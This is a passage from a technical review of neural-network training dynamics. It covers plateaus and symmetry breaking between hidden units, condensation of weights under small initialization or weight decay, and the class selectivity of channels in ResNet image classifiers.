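| Inputs per unit | Typical starting difference | Time to reach 0.5 | Share of that time spent below 0.05 |
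|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.4/C | none |
| 784 | 0.036 | 2.6/C | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 3.9/C | 41% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 8.5/C | 73% |

Going from ten thousand inputs to a hundred million only about doubles the escape time, measured in examples per input. Inoue and colleagues derived the growth rate near the saddle, and for perpendicular teacher vectors of length one their formula gives $C \approx 0.066\gamma$ in the same units of time. At a learning rate of 0.1, a student with 10,000 inputs would need about 600 examples per input, or 6 million in total. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the time the student takes to reach the saddle and assumes the difference hasn't changed much on the way there.

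The last column matters for Prediction 3, that the overlaps split abruptly. Growing from 0.05 to 0.5 always takes 2.3/C. With 10,000 inputs that is more than half of the escape, so the split would look fairly gradual. The split looks abrupt only if the wait before it is much longer, and because the wait grows logarithmically, that requires enormous networks or very small starting weights. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* conjectures that in its model, where heads first move together, the transition becomes perfectly sharp in the limit if time is measured in units of $\ln(\sqrt{D}/\eta)$, where $D$ is the number of entries in each token's vector. Real layers are far from that limit.

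Escape times also vary between runs because $d(0)$ is random. In about 8% of runs, the starting difference is less than a tenth of its typical size, which adds at least 2.3/C to the escape time. That is an increase of nearly 60% with 10,000 inputs and 27% with a hundred million.

The same formula may explain why rounding errors were enough to break the symmetry in Blumenfeld and colleagues' network. Single-precision rounding errors are around $10^{-7}$ of a number's size. A starting difference of $10^{-7}$ would take a time of 15.4/C to grow to 0.5, about four times as long as a random start with 10,000 inputs. Their network is far from the classic model, so this estimate is very rough, but it makes a delay of a few epochs out of 300 unsurprising.

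Noise from random batches can't separate identical units. For nearly identical units, its effect is proportional to their difference, so it multiplies $d$ by a random factor at each step. Chen and colleagues show that in one dimension this lowers the typical growth rate of $d$ from $C$ to $C - \zeta^2/2$, where $\zeta$ is the strength of the noise. The rate falls because equally frequent increases and decreases of 10% shrink a quantity over time, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. If $\zeta^2/2$ is larger than $C$, noise pulls the units together even though separating them would reduce the loss. Since $\zeta^2$ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, a high learning rate with small batches could in principle prolong the symmetric phase or make it permanent.

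### What makes the plateau longer

The predicted effect of the starting overlaps appears in solutions of the classic equations. Yoshida and Okada solved them for 100 random starts with $N = 10^5$ and 100 with $N = 10^7$, and the plateau was slightly longer for the larger $N$. Richert and colleagues changed the variance of the starting overlaps directly and found that the plateau's length depended on the logarithm of the variance, with a smaller variance giving a longer plateau.

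Richert and colleagues also found that the plateau's length is proportional to the number of student units, while its height doesn't depend on that number. The length depends on the number of units because they divide the student's output by it, which makes each unit's gradient smaller by the same factor. When they multiplied the learning rate by the number of units to compensate, the curves for different widths coincided.

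The similarity of the teacher's units has a much larger effect. If two teacher vectors are at a small angle $\kappa$, distinguishing them reduces the student's error only slightly. Inoue and colleagues found that $C$ is roughly proportional to $\sin^2\kappa$, and by their formula the escape is about 36 times slower at 10 degrees than at 90. The plateaus they measured grew even faster, roughly as $\kappa^{-3}$, so halving the angle made the plateau about eight times longer. They suggest that similar teacher vectors also bring the student closer to the saddle, so the escape would start from a smaller difference. On real tasks, a network might therefore separate dogs from trucks early but still treat two breeds of terrier alike much later, in which case there would be no single moment of specialization.

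Inoue and colleagues' equations also explain why natural gradient descent has almost no plateau. Under ordinary gradient descent, the angle between the two student vectors grows at a rate proportional to the angle itself, so the units separate most slowly when they are most alike. Under natural gradient descent, the rate is inversely proportional to the angle, so nearly identical units separate fastest. The escape time no longer grows logarithmically as the initial angle shrinks, and the student leaves the saddle quickly however close it gets.

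The logarithmic rule fails for very wide networks. In the analysis by Zhou and colleagues, the term that makes an overlap grow in proportion to its size vanishes during the early collective learning, and a weaker one takes over. An individual student-teacher overlap $\omega$ then grows according to

$$\frac{d\omega}{dt} = c\,\omega^{r-1}$$

where $r$ is at least 3 and depends on the activation function. For $r = 3$, which covers the usual S-shaped curves, the time to grow from $\omega_0$ to 0.5 is $(1/\omega_0 - 2)/c$. That is 98/c for a starting overlap of 0.01 and 9,998/c for 0.0001. A starting overlap a hundred times smaller now means a wait about a hundred times longer, where the classic rule would only double it.

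The constant $c$ also shrinks as the network grows. If the number of inputs grows with the width and the learning rate is fixed, the number of training steps before specialization increases roughly as the 2.5th power of the width for $r = 3$. Zhou and colleagues' simulations, with up to 560 hidden units and 560 inputs, closely matched the predicted powers. If real layers behave more like this than like the classic model, their units could stay unspecialized for a very long time while the loss keeps falling for other reasons.

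### What to look for in checkpoints

The theory predicts a period in which the units' overlaps with the target are clearly above chance and still equal. A study of checkpoints should therefore look for this symmetry some way into training. Equal overlaps at step zero are not evidence of a symmetric phase, because every overlap is then zero up to chance.

The overlaps should be equal across units, but not necessarily across components. All four overlaps were the same in the two-unit example because the two teacher units mattered equally. If a real network learns one component sooner than another, every unit will overlap more with the first, but the units can still be perfectly symmetric. So a fair way to test for symmetry is to check, one component at a time, whether all units have the same overlap with it.

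One way to do this is to divide the difference between two units' overlaps with a component by their average size. At a random start, the difference and the average are both of order $\eta/\sqrt{N}$, so the ratio is erratic and usually not small. On the plateau it should fall close to zero. After specialization, one overlap is near 1 and the other near 0, so the ratio is about 2. A symmetric phase would appear as a dip in the ratio. If a study's first checkpoint comes after the dip, the units would already differ in every measurement.

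The expected overlaps can be small even during the dip. A vector halfway between $M$ perpendicular teacher vectors has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{M}$ with each. This is 0.71 for two components but only 0.1 for a hundred, compared with a chance level of 0.036 for 784 inputs. With many components, a network in its symmetric phase could easily look as if it had learned none of them.

We shouldn't expect every layer to show a symmetric phase. A 3 × 3 filter applied to a grayscale image has nine weights, so its starting overlaps differ by about 0.33, and by the formula it should separate in a tenth of the time taken by a unit with 10,000 inputs. If such filters specialize without a plateau, that doesn't refute the theory, because the theory assumes a large number of inputs.

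The evidence against it would be stronger if wide-input units' overlaps with each component separated as fast as they grew, so that the ratio never dipped. Researchers could also shrink the starting weights. Each tenfold reduction in $\eta$ should lengthen the wait by the same amount, 2.3/C, as long as the smaller weights don't slow training in other ways. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* reports that its version of the rule holds on data made from handwritten digits when $\eta$ shrinks and the number of inputs stays fixed. A plateau whose length didn't depend on the starting weights would probably have some cause other than permutation symmetry.

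## Do small networks trained on images show the plateau and the split?

Small networks trained on images show the plateau, at least when their starting weights are tiny, and they later reach a lower error than a single unit could. But the experiments recorded only the error, so the split in the overlaps is an inference.

### The hidden manifold model

The main evidence comes from Goldt and colleagues' study of structured data. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but most settings of those pixels look like noise. Estimates cited in the study suggest that MNIST images vary in only about 14 independent ways, and that CIFAR10 photographs, which have 3,072 numbers each, vary in about 35.

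Their hidden manifold model produces artificial data with this property. It draws a short list of $D$ random numbers, $\mathbf{c}$, and turns it into a long input $\mathbf{x}$ through a fixed matrix $F$ and a nonlinear function $f$. A teacher network then computes the label $y^*$ from the short list:

$$\mathbf{x} = f\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{c}F}{\sqrt{D}}\right) \qquad\qquad y^* = \sum_m \tilde v_m\, \tilde g\!\left(\frac{\tilde{\mathbf{w}}_m\cdot\mathbf{c}}{\sqrt{D}}\right)$$

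The label depends on the hidden coordinates $\mathbf{c}$, just as a photograph's label depends on what it shows, not on particular pixels.

The student receives only $\mathbf{x}$, so its weight vectors have more entries than the teacher's, and the dot product between them is undefined. $R$ is instead the covariance between the weighted sums of a student unit and a teacher unit. When $N$ and $D$ are both large, these sums are jointly Gaussian even though the inputs are not, so the overlaps still determine the error.

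Goldt and colleagues trained 100 networks on CIFAR10 for one epoch from different starting weights. Some images were easy and others hard for nearly every network. Data from the hidden manifold model also had such easy and hard examples, but data with independent Gaussian inputs did not.

### Comparing networks of different widths

Real images come without a teacher network, so Goldt and colleagues looked for specialization by comparing networks of different widths. As in the two-unit example, if all the units in a wide network have the same incoming weights, a single unit with their combined outgoing weight gives the same output. The wide network then can't do better than the best one-unit network, so the plateau should be at the one-unit network's error. If the wide network's error falls below that level, at least two of its units must have different incoming weights.

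The researchers trained two-layer networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. The hidden units used the error function (erf), the same S-shaped curve as in the classic theory. The networks had 784 inputs, and their starting weights in both layers were random with a standard deviation of 0.001. Training used a learning rate of 0.2 and batches of 32 images, and the curves are averages over ten runs. The researchers did the same with CIFAR10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, after dividing each dataset's ten classes into two fairly arbitrary groups. One Fashion MNIST group contained T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, sandals and bags.

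On artificial data from a ten-unit teacher, every student's error first fell to roughly the level of a one-unit student. The errors of students with more units later dropped below this plateau, and larger students reached lower errors. The same happened on all three image datasets.

On CIFAR10, the error began to rise again after several epochs because the networks overfit. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, describe a similar pattern in a two-unit network trained on artificial data with one input. They prove that with noisy labels the ideal solution is almost never a stationary point of the training loss, so training moves past it. In Goldt and colleagues' experiments, ReLU networks also progressed from simpler to more complex functions, but the runs varied so much that averages were uninformative, and some runs got stuck at poor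 solutions for a long time.

The tiny starting weights probably made the plateau easier to see. With 784 inputs, the classic model's formula gives an escape time of 9.5/C for an initial weight scale of 0.001, compared with 2.6/C for a scale of 1. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes fixed outgoing weights, and Goldt and colleagues trained theirs.

### What the error curves leave open

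Goldt and colleagues plotted overlaps only for artificial data. For the image networks they showed only error curves, even though unit-to-unit overlaps can be computed without a teacher. The curves are good evidence for Prediction 1, that early learning gets about as far as a single unit would, but they provide much less evidence about the symmetric phase and the split.

One problem is that networks can have equal errors without having identical units. While the weights are small, the S-shaped curve is nearly a straight line, and the output depends only on the weighted sum of the units' weight vectors. Two units with weights $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{d}$ and equal outgoing weights then give the same output as two units with weights $\mathbf{u}$, however large the difference $\mathbf{d}$ is within that range. Worschech and Rosenow note that with fully linear units the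 error doesn't depend on the size of either network at all. Shared early curves could therefore come from near-linear units that aren't alike. (Linear networks would never break away later, so this can explain only the early part.)

Small starting weights can also make networks of different widths behave alike. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) approximates early training by a function of the data and shows that this function does not depend on the number of neurons. Small starting weights can also produce a plateau. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) explains that a network whose weights are all near zero starts close to a saddle point and stays there until it escapes. The error on that plateau should equal that of a network that always outputs zero, which distinguishes it from a plateau at the one-unit level.

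Goldt and colleagues' interpretation has theoretical support, however. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) develops a theory in which training moves from one saddle to another, first reaching solutions that need few hidden units.

Two networks with equal error may not have learned the same function. In a two-class task, two classifiers that are each right on 80% of images may agree on every image or on only 60% of them. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) measures how much of the information a convolutional network's predictions give about the labels is explained by a shallower network's predictions. On a two-class version of CIFAR10, the shallower network explained the deeper one's early behavior much better than an arbitrary classifier of the same accuracy would. This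 makes it more plausible that wide networks first learn what small ones learn, but it doesn't show what the individual units are doing.

Once a wide network beats the best one-unit network later in training, its units must have become different in a useful way. They may not have specialized, though, because each could still respond to a mixture of several parts of the task.

The curves also can't test Prediction 4, that the loss drops at the same time as the overlaps split. Goldt and colleagues infer specialization from the drop in error, so the two necessarily coincide. Testing the prediction would require saving checkpoints during training and measuring the correlations between units' responses. On the plateau, these should be close to 1 or −1. Both signs are possible because flipping the signs of an erf unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

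### Overlaps on generated images

Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) have come closest to measuring the overlaps on images, using a known teacher, in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*. They trained a generative model on CIFAR10 and used it to produce each new image from 3,072 random numbers. A two-unit teacher with random weights labeled each image from those random numbers, and a two-unit student learned to predict the labels from the images. They calculated the overlaps $Q$ and $R$ throughout a single training run, and both the overlaps and the error closely followed the theory's equations.

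The theory can handle image-like inputs, even though pixels are neither independent nor Gaussian. The equations need only the covariances among the pixels and between the pixels and the image generator's random inputs. But the task was artificial. A random two-unit teacher guarantees two components for the student to separate, and nobody knows whether tasks like "odd or even" or "cat or truck" have such components.

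### Why the plateau is plain on IRIS and seldom seen on MNIST

Yoshida and Okada, by contrast, saw a clear plateau in ordinary training curves on IRIS, a classic dataset of four measurements per flower, but not on MNIST. They trained small ReLU networks to classify the inputs, with four hidden units for IRIS and 20 for MNIST, and overlaid the loss curves of 100 runs per dataset.

The MNIST and IRIS networks also differed in their number of output units, because MNIST has ten classes and IRIS has three. Yoshida and Okada cite earlier work in which more output units weakened the plateau, so they also trained the same type of two-unit student on outputs from a two-unit teacher, taking only the inputs from IRIS or MNIST. The loss curves still differed dramatically.

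They base their explanation on the eigenvalues of the input covariance matrix, which are the variances of the inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. They give an average eigenvalue of about 15.9 for IRIS and 0.112 for MNIST. In their equations, low variance makes the plateau longer and lower.

This happens because small inputs keep the hidden units on the nearly straight part of their S-shaped curve. Two units can then do hardly anything that one can't, so the error left on the plateau is small, and so is the gradient that would separate them. For two perpendicular teacher vectors of length one and a small learning rate, the classic error formula and Worschech and Rosenow's formula for the escape time give these values:

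| Variance of each input | Plateau error, relative to a student that outputs nothing | Escape time, relative to variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15.9 (IRIS average) | 20% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 3.5% | 1 |
| 0.112 (MNIST average) | 0.13% | 190 |

At the IRIS value, a fifth of the error remains on the plateau, so the plateau is easy to see. At the MNIST value, the network removes 99.87% of the error before it reaches the plateau, then stays there thousands of times longer. Someone watching the loss would probably conclude that training had finished. Yoshida and Okada therefore warn against saying that MNIST has no plateau, since it may have a very long and low one.

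The two averages match the datasets' mean squared inputs, which include the effect of the inputs' nonzero means. After subtracting the means, the average variance is about 1.1 for IRIS measurements in centimeters and 0.07 for MNIST pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The ratio falls from about 140 to 17. By the same formula, the plateaus would then be at about 4% for IRIS and 0.05% for MNIST, so MNIST's would still be much harder to see. The theory assumes inputs with mean zero, so it is a less exact guide to the raw data.

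### Uneven inputs shorten the plateau

Real inputs also vary more in some directions than in others, which shortens the plateau. Yoshida and Okada kept the average variance at 1 and gave half the directions a higher variance than the other half. The plateau became shorter as the gap between the two variances grew.

Worschech and Rosenow's formula shows why. When the average variance is fixed and the teacher vectors are perpendicular, the escape time is inversely proportional to the average of the squared variances. If all variances are 1, that average is 1. If half are 0.3 and half are 1.7, it is 1.49, so the escape takes about a third less time. The high-variance directions speed up the separation by more than the low-variance ones slow it down.

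They then used variances that follow a power law, as those of many real datasets roughly do. The $l$-th largest variance is proportional to $1/l^{1+\beta}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a steeper decline. For large networks with as many student units as teacher units, the escape time scales as

$$\tau_{\text{esc}} \sim \frac{M^2}{\gamma L}$$

where $M$ is the number of teacher units, $L$ the number of distinct variances and $\gamma$ the learning rate. Doubling the number of distinct variances halves the escape time, but doubling the number of teacher units quadruples it. An image task with many components could therefore still have a long plateau despite its uneven inputs.

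Uneven inputs also make the plateau less uniform. In a run with four student and four teacher units, the student-teacher overlaps settled at four different heights, one for each teacher unit. The student units were still symmetric, because they all overlapped equally with any given teacher unit. The plateau's height and length can also vary between runs, even with very many inputs.

Worschech and Rosenow tested part of their theory on CIFAR-5m, a large set of CIFAR-like images, and the predicted error matched the simulations. But the test used a single linear unit, which has no other unit to separate from, so it provides no evidence about plateaus or specialization.

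The two sets of MNIST results are compatible. Goldt and colleagues used tiny starting weights, a single output and a task that one hidden unit handles poorly, all of which should make a plateau easier to see. Yoshida and Okada used a classifier with ten outputs and looked for a flat stretch in its loss curve. Training a one-unit network on the same data would have given them a reference level for finding a plateau too low to notice by eye.

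## Do hidden units grow more alike before they grow apart?

Hidden units grow more alike first if their starting weights are very small. With starting weights of ordinary size, they may group weakly, not at all, or only after the network has fitted its training data. The evidence comes from research on condensation, in which units gather into a few groups whose members' weights point in nearly the same direction. Researchers measure condensation directly in the weights, which provides evidence that the error curves of image networks do not.

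### How to read a cosine-similarity matrix

To look for condensation, researchers take one layer at one checkpoint and compute the cosine between every pair of weight vectors. They plot these values as a colored grid, where row $i$, column $j$ shows the cosine between units $i$ and $j$. At initialization, the off-diagonal entries are close to 0 in a layer with many inputs. Once units have condensed, the grid has solid blocks of values near 1 or −1.

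The blocks show up only when similar units are next to each other, so researchers often reorder the units first. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) put two units in the same group if their cosine similarity is above 0.7. That allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between them, so a neat block can contain fairly different units.

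The meaning of a block depends on the activation function. Two ReLU units with the same direction can be replaced by one, because their outputs are proportional. This is only approximately true for tanh, an S-shaped curve much like erf. With tanh and erf, units with opposite directions are also near-duplicates, but with ReLU they are not.

Units can also share a direction but differ in their biases, the constants they add before applying the activation function. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Shi, Wei and Liang, 2022) constructs a network that solves an artificial classification task with every weight vector pointing the same way. Its units have different biases, so they switch on at different thresholds. A cosine matrix that leaves out the biases would make these units look identical.

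### Small starting weights bring units together early

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding the Condensation of Neural Networks at Initial Training*, trained a network on CIFAR-10. It had the convolutional part of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, followed by two layers of 1,024 units. The starting weights in those two layers had a standard deviation of about 0.00003, roughly a thousandth of the usual size. After 20 epochs, the input weights of the tanh units in the first of the two layers had aligned along one direction or its opposite. The loss was still above 70% of its starting value, so the units grouped before the network had learned much.

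Chen, Luo and Wang (2024), in *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks*, give equations that explain why. While the weights are tiny, tanh is almost a straight line, and for a network with one hidden layer the equations reduce to

$$\frac{d\mathbf{w}_k}{dt} \approx a_k\,\mathbf{v} \qquad\qquad \frac{da_k}{dt} \approx \mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

where $a_k$ is the outgoing weight of unit $k$ and $\mathbf{v}$ is the average of the input multiplied by the desired output. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ is the same for every unit. A unit's component along $\mathbf{v}$ and its outgoing weight make each other grow exponentially, while its other components hardly change. All the units therefore end up near the line through $\mathbf{v}$, on one side or the other. In the two-unit example from the classic theory, $\mathbf{v}$ points along $\mathbf{w}^*_1 + \mathbf{w}^*_2$, so early condensation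 is the same collective turn that leads to the plateau.

Hidden units grow more alike only if their shared movement is larger than the random differences in their starting weights, so the size of those weights matters. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues used Adam, a variant of gradient descent in which each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Their learning rate for tanh was $3\times10^{-8}$, so 20 epochs on all 50,000 training images could move a weight by about 0.0002. That is eight times the typical starting weight in their network, but less than 1% of an ordinary starting weight. Their learning rate was also far lower than normal, so the experiment is better evidence that this can happen in an image network than that it usually does.

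In Zhou, Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the number of early groups depended on the shape of the activation function near zero, so the groups don't correspond to parts of the task. Tanh units condensed onto one line, units with the activation $x\tanh x$ onto two, and units with $x^2\tanh x$ onto three. The same pattern appeared inside a single network with five hidden layers and a different activation function in each. These results fit Prediction 1, that units learn the same thing before they divide up the task, although some activation functions allow more than one shared direction.

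### When the groups split

Condensation onto a single direction is good evidence of a symmetric phase, even without a teacher network. If the units all point the same way, they all have the same cosine with any given component of the target. A later separation shows that the units have differentiated, but isn't enough to show that they have specialized.

Chen, Luo and Wang describe the closest match to the specialization signature. In their two-layer networks with small starting weights, the loss is flat while the units align, then falls as the aligned units grow. It flattens again as the network approaches a state where training nearly stops, then falls a second time as the weights separate.

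The second flat stretch corresponds to the classic plateau. The first is an extra one, during which the network's output is still close to zero. Chen, Luo and Wang prove that for wide networks the first fall ends after a time proportional to the logarithm of the width, and that the second plateau outlasts any fixed multiple of that logarithm. In their equations, the error on the second plateau is about that of the best linear function of the input. They support the final separation with experiments and heuristic arguments, but do not prove it.

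The split can also happen in several steps. In their overview of condensation, Xu and colleagues trained 100 ReLU units, with starting weights of about 0.0001, to fit a function of one variable made of four ReLU pieces. The units first gathered in a few directions, and the number of directions then increased. Xu and colleagues report that this pattern is typical. It resembles the signature, but with a series of smaller splits instead of the single split in the two-unit model.

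Some networks can perform well without their hidden units growing apart. Xu and colleagues trained an MNIST network from starting weights with a standard deviation of about $10^{-8}$. Its 32 channels ended training in blocks, but it still reached 97.62% accuracy on the test images. Because the channels used tanh, this layer did little more than a single filter could. The later layer could still weigh each position in the filtered image separately, which was apparently enough to distinguish the digits.

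### Ordinary starting weights

Shi and colleagues found grouping without unusually small weights. They trained two-layer networks with 50 hidden units to distinguish two classes of images, using standard random starting weights. They then turned the cosines into a two-dimensional map on which similar units lie close together. The weights gradually formed these clusters:

| Task | Clusters of first-layer weights |
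|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 or 1 (MNIST) | 2 |
| Airplane or automobile (CIFAR-10) | 2 |
| House-number digit 0 or 1 (SVHN) | 4 |

Two clusters may reflect only one shared direction. On artificial data, where Shi and colleagues knew the useful direction, units gathered around either that direction or its opposite, depending on the signs of their outgoing weights. The best-aligned unit had a cosine of 0.85 with the useful direction after one training step and 0.997 after two. On the image tasks, they report that clusters form but not that a single group forms and later splits, so the results support only the first half of the signature, in which units grow more alike.

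Grouping was weaker in deeper networks. Shi and colleagues also trained two wide versions of ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes from automobiles and examined the filters at epochs 0, 3 and 20. Most of the change came in the first three epochs. In the first block of the narrower network, the filters in two clusters had average cosines of 0.62 and 0.70 with their cluster's center, which implies cosines of only about 0.4 to 0.5 between typical pairs of filters in the same cluster. The researchers picked the clusters by hand at epoch 20, so these numbers don't show that most filters had grouped. The weak grouping suggests that real images contain many useful patterns, which makes filters less likely to gather around the same one.

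Condensation can also differ between layers. Xu and colleagues examined a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, and found clear condensation in the last convolutional layer but much less in the first. The finished network alone can't show whether the last layer's filters grouped early or late in training.

Dropout separates identical units, but it can also cause condensation when training starts from ordinary weights. The units left on at each step must compensate for those switched off, which favors units with similar functions.

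### Query weights in transformers

Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked for condensation in small transformers with one attention head per layer. Each input was nine numbers, two of which stood for arithmetic operations to apply to the number before them. The researchers compared the rows of the first layer's query matrix, each of which computes one entry of a token's query. These rows all belong to one head, so their similarity doesn't show whether different heads resemble each other.

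In a two-layer model, the rows condensed onto a few directions when the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.008, but not when it was 0.05, the usual size for 400 inputs. In a three-layer model with the usual starting size, the rows condensed more as the researchers raised the learning rate and the weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The matrix that turns each token into a list of numbers didn't condense even with small starting weights, because the model has to distinguish between tokens.

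The rotation symmetry of queries and keys makes blocks in a query matrix harder to interpret than blocks in a hidden layer. If half the rows point one way and half in a perpendicular direction, a rotation can spread them over many directions between the two. The number of independent directions is still two, so counting those is safer than counting blocks.

### Weight decay can bring units together after the data are fitted

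In October 2026, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, described networks that fit their data first and condense later. Their main example had 200 ReLU units, one input and four training points, which came from a function made of two ReLU pieces. Training went through three stages:

1. In the fitting stage, the training loss fell to its minimum by update 447, while the units still pointed in widely scattered directions.
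2. In the compression stage, weight decay shrank the units' contributions until they leveled off around update 16,000. The directions began to narrow but remained dispersed.
3. In the condensation stage, the units closed up into tight groups, which were clear by update 80,000.

Weight decay shortens a weight vector without turning it, so it causes the grouping indirectly. It leaves a small error in the network's fit, and this error turns the units toward a limited number of directions. As the weights shrink, the error grows and its effect on the units gets stronger. With the settings in this experiment, weight decay alone would halve a unit's contribution about every 3,500 updates, which explains why grouping took so much longer than fitting.

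Xu, Lin and colleagues also varied the starting weights and the weight decay:

| Standard deviation of starting weights | Weight decay | Fitting | Directions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | none | within a few hundred updates | scattered |
| 0.12 | 0.001 | within a few hundred updates | two main groups |
| 0.005 | none | slower | two main groups |

The last two networks end up much alike, so you can't tell from a final checkpoint which route a network took. Another comparison used two small transformers that differed only in weight decay. A strong weight decay of 0.8 aligned the rows of the query and key matrices, but the comparison doesn't show that this happened after the model had fitted its data.

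Late grouping conflicts with the specialization signature. The units don't learn the same thing first, and no plateau with equal overlaps comes before the main fall in the training loss. Only Prediction 4 partly matches. The error on new inputs, which is also what the classic theory's loss measures, fell late, as the units grouped and the learned function approached the true one. But these units started scattered and became more alike, whereas in the theory nearly identical units separate. It is also unclear whether the groups match parts of the task, because in further experiments with three-piece functions the units formed more groups than the functions had pieces.

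A rise in similarity between hidden units from one checkpoint to the next is ambiguous without the loss curve. It fits the pattern of units growing alike before they grow apart if it comes before or during the first large fall in the loss and the units later separate as the loss falls again. If the training loss has already reached its minimum, weight decay is a more likely explanation than that the units are about to separate.

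## When do the channels of a convolutional network become selective?

In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the channels start to favor particular classes of image within about the first fifth of the first epoch. Most layers then lose some of this selectivity over the next few epochs. The usual measure of selectivity can't distinguish a layer whose channels favor different classes from one whose channels all respond mainly to dogs. Each channel in the second layer would seem specialized, but the layer would not have divided up the task at all.

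### The class selectivity index

Each channel of a convolutional layer applies one filter at every position of the image, which gives a grid of responses. In deeper layers, the filter covers a small patch of every channel in the layer below, so a 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels has 576 weights. Channels have the same permutation symmetry as ordinary hidden units.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure from neuroscience to describe what a channel responds to. They averaged the channel's response over all positions in an image, and then over all the images of each class. If $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of these class averages and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the mean of the others, the class selectivity index is

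$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

The responses come after a ReLU, so they are never negative and the index lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the channel responds equally to every class on average, and 1 if it responds to only one class. A channel with an average response of 3 to dogs and 1 to everything else has an index of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues point out that a channel with a little information about every class gets a low score. The index is also lower for a channel that detects something many classes share. Suppose a channel in a network with 1,000 classes has an average response of 3 to some classes and 1 to the rest:

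| Classes with the higher response | SI |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.46 |
| 300 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.20 |

A wheel detector might resemble the second row and a fur detector the third.

Chance also raises the index, because the highest of many noisy averages is always above their mean. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes. If a channel's responses had nothing to do with class, and their standard deviation equaled their mean, its index would be about 0.19. If it responded rarely but strongly, with a standard deviation three times its mean, the index would be about 0.4. The index can therefore rise during training just because responses become sparser. Shuffling the class labels at each checkpoint would show how much of the index is due to chance.

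### The rise and fall in ResNet-50

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ten ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs, each from different random weights. Each network's main layers form four modules, numbered 4 to 7 from shallow to deep. Each module is a stack of blocks, and a skip connection adds each block's input to its output. At every epoch, the researchers used the 50,000 validation images to compute the index for the output channels of every block.

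The average index rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. In modules 4, 5 and 6 it then fell rapidly over three to five epochs before slowly leveling off, at about 0.2 to 0.3 in modules 4 and 5 and about 0.4 in module 6. In module 7, nearest the output, it stayed high and settled at about 0.7. A channel with an index of 0.7 responds more than five times as strongly to its favorite class as it does, on average, to the other classes, while a channel with an index of 0.3 responds less than twice as strongly.

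To see the rise in more detail, Ranadive and colleagues also saved a network ten times per epoch, after every 1,000 batches of 128 images. The index had risen in all modules after 2,000 batches, and the rise was most prominent during the first few thousand.

However, in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which have fewer layers and a quarter as many channels per layer, the early rise appeared only in modules 6 and 7.

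### Are selective channels important in a trained network?

Researchers had already debated whether class-selective channels do anything useful, mostly by studying networks at the end of training. Morcos and colleagues switched off units one at a time and compared how much performance dropped with each unit's selectivity index. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing a more selective channel tended to hurt performance less. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

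Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that ablating single units can't settle the question, because other channels may do the same job. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective channels. They therefore added a term to the training loss, $-\alpha$ times the mean selectivity index, which discourages selectivity when $\alpha$ is negative and encourages it when $\alpha$ is positive. They trained 20 networks for each setting, each from a different random seed.

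For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, less selectivity was better up to a point:

| Mean SI | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.35 (no penalty) | 51.57% |
| 0.22 | 53.60% |
| 0.12 | no significant difference from no penalty |

In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, reducing the selectivity index by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity was much more harmful. Even the weakest setting lowered ResNet-18's accuracy, and a strong one brought it down to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the penalized networks had moved their selectivity from single channels to combinations of channels. The most selective combinations they could find also became less selective, so the penalty had suppressed selectivity rather than moved it.

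There is also evidence that individual channels matter. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) identified the four units whose removal most damaged a scene classifier's recognition of ski resorts, and these units detected things typical of ski resorts. This is compatible with the weak effects on overall accuracy, since a network with 1,000 equally common classes could stop recognizing one class entirely and lose at most 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. Removing many units together can also give a different result. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments of this kind that suggested selectivity is mildly beneficial.

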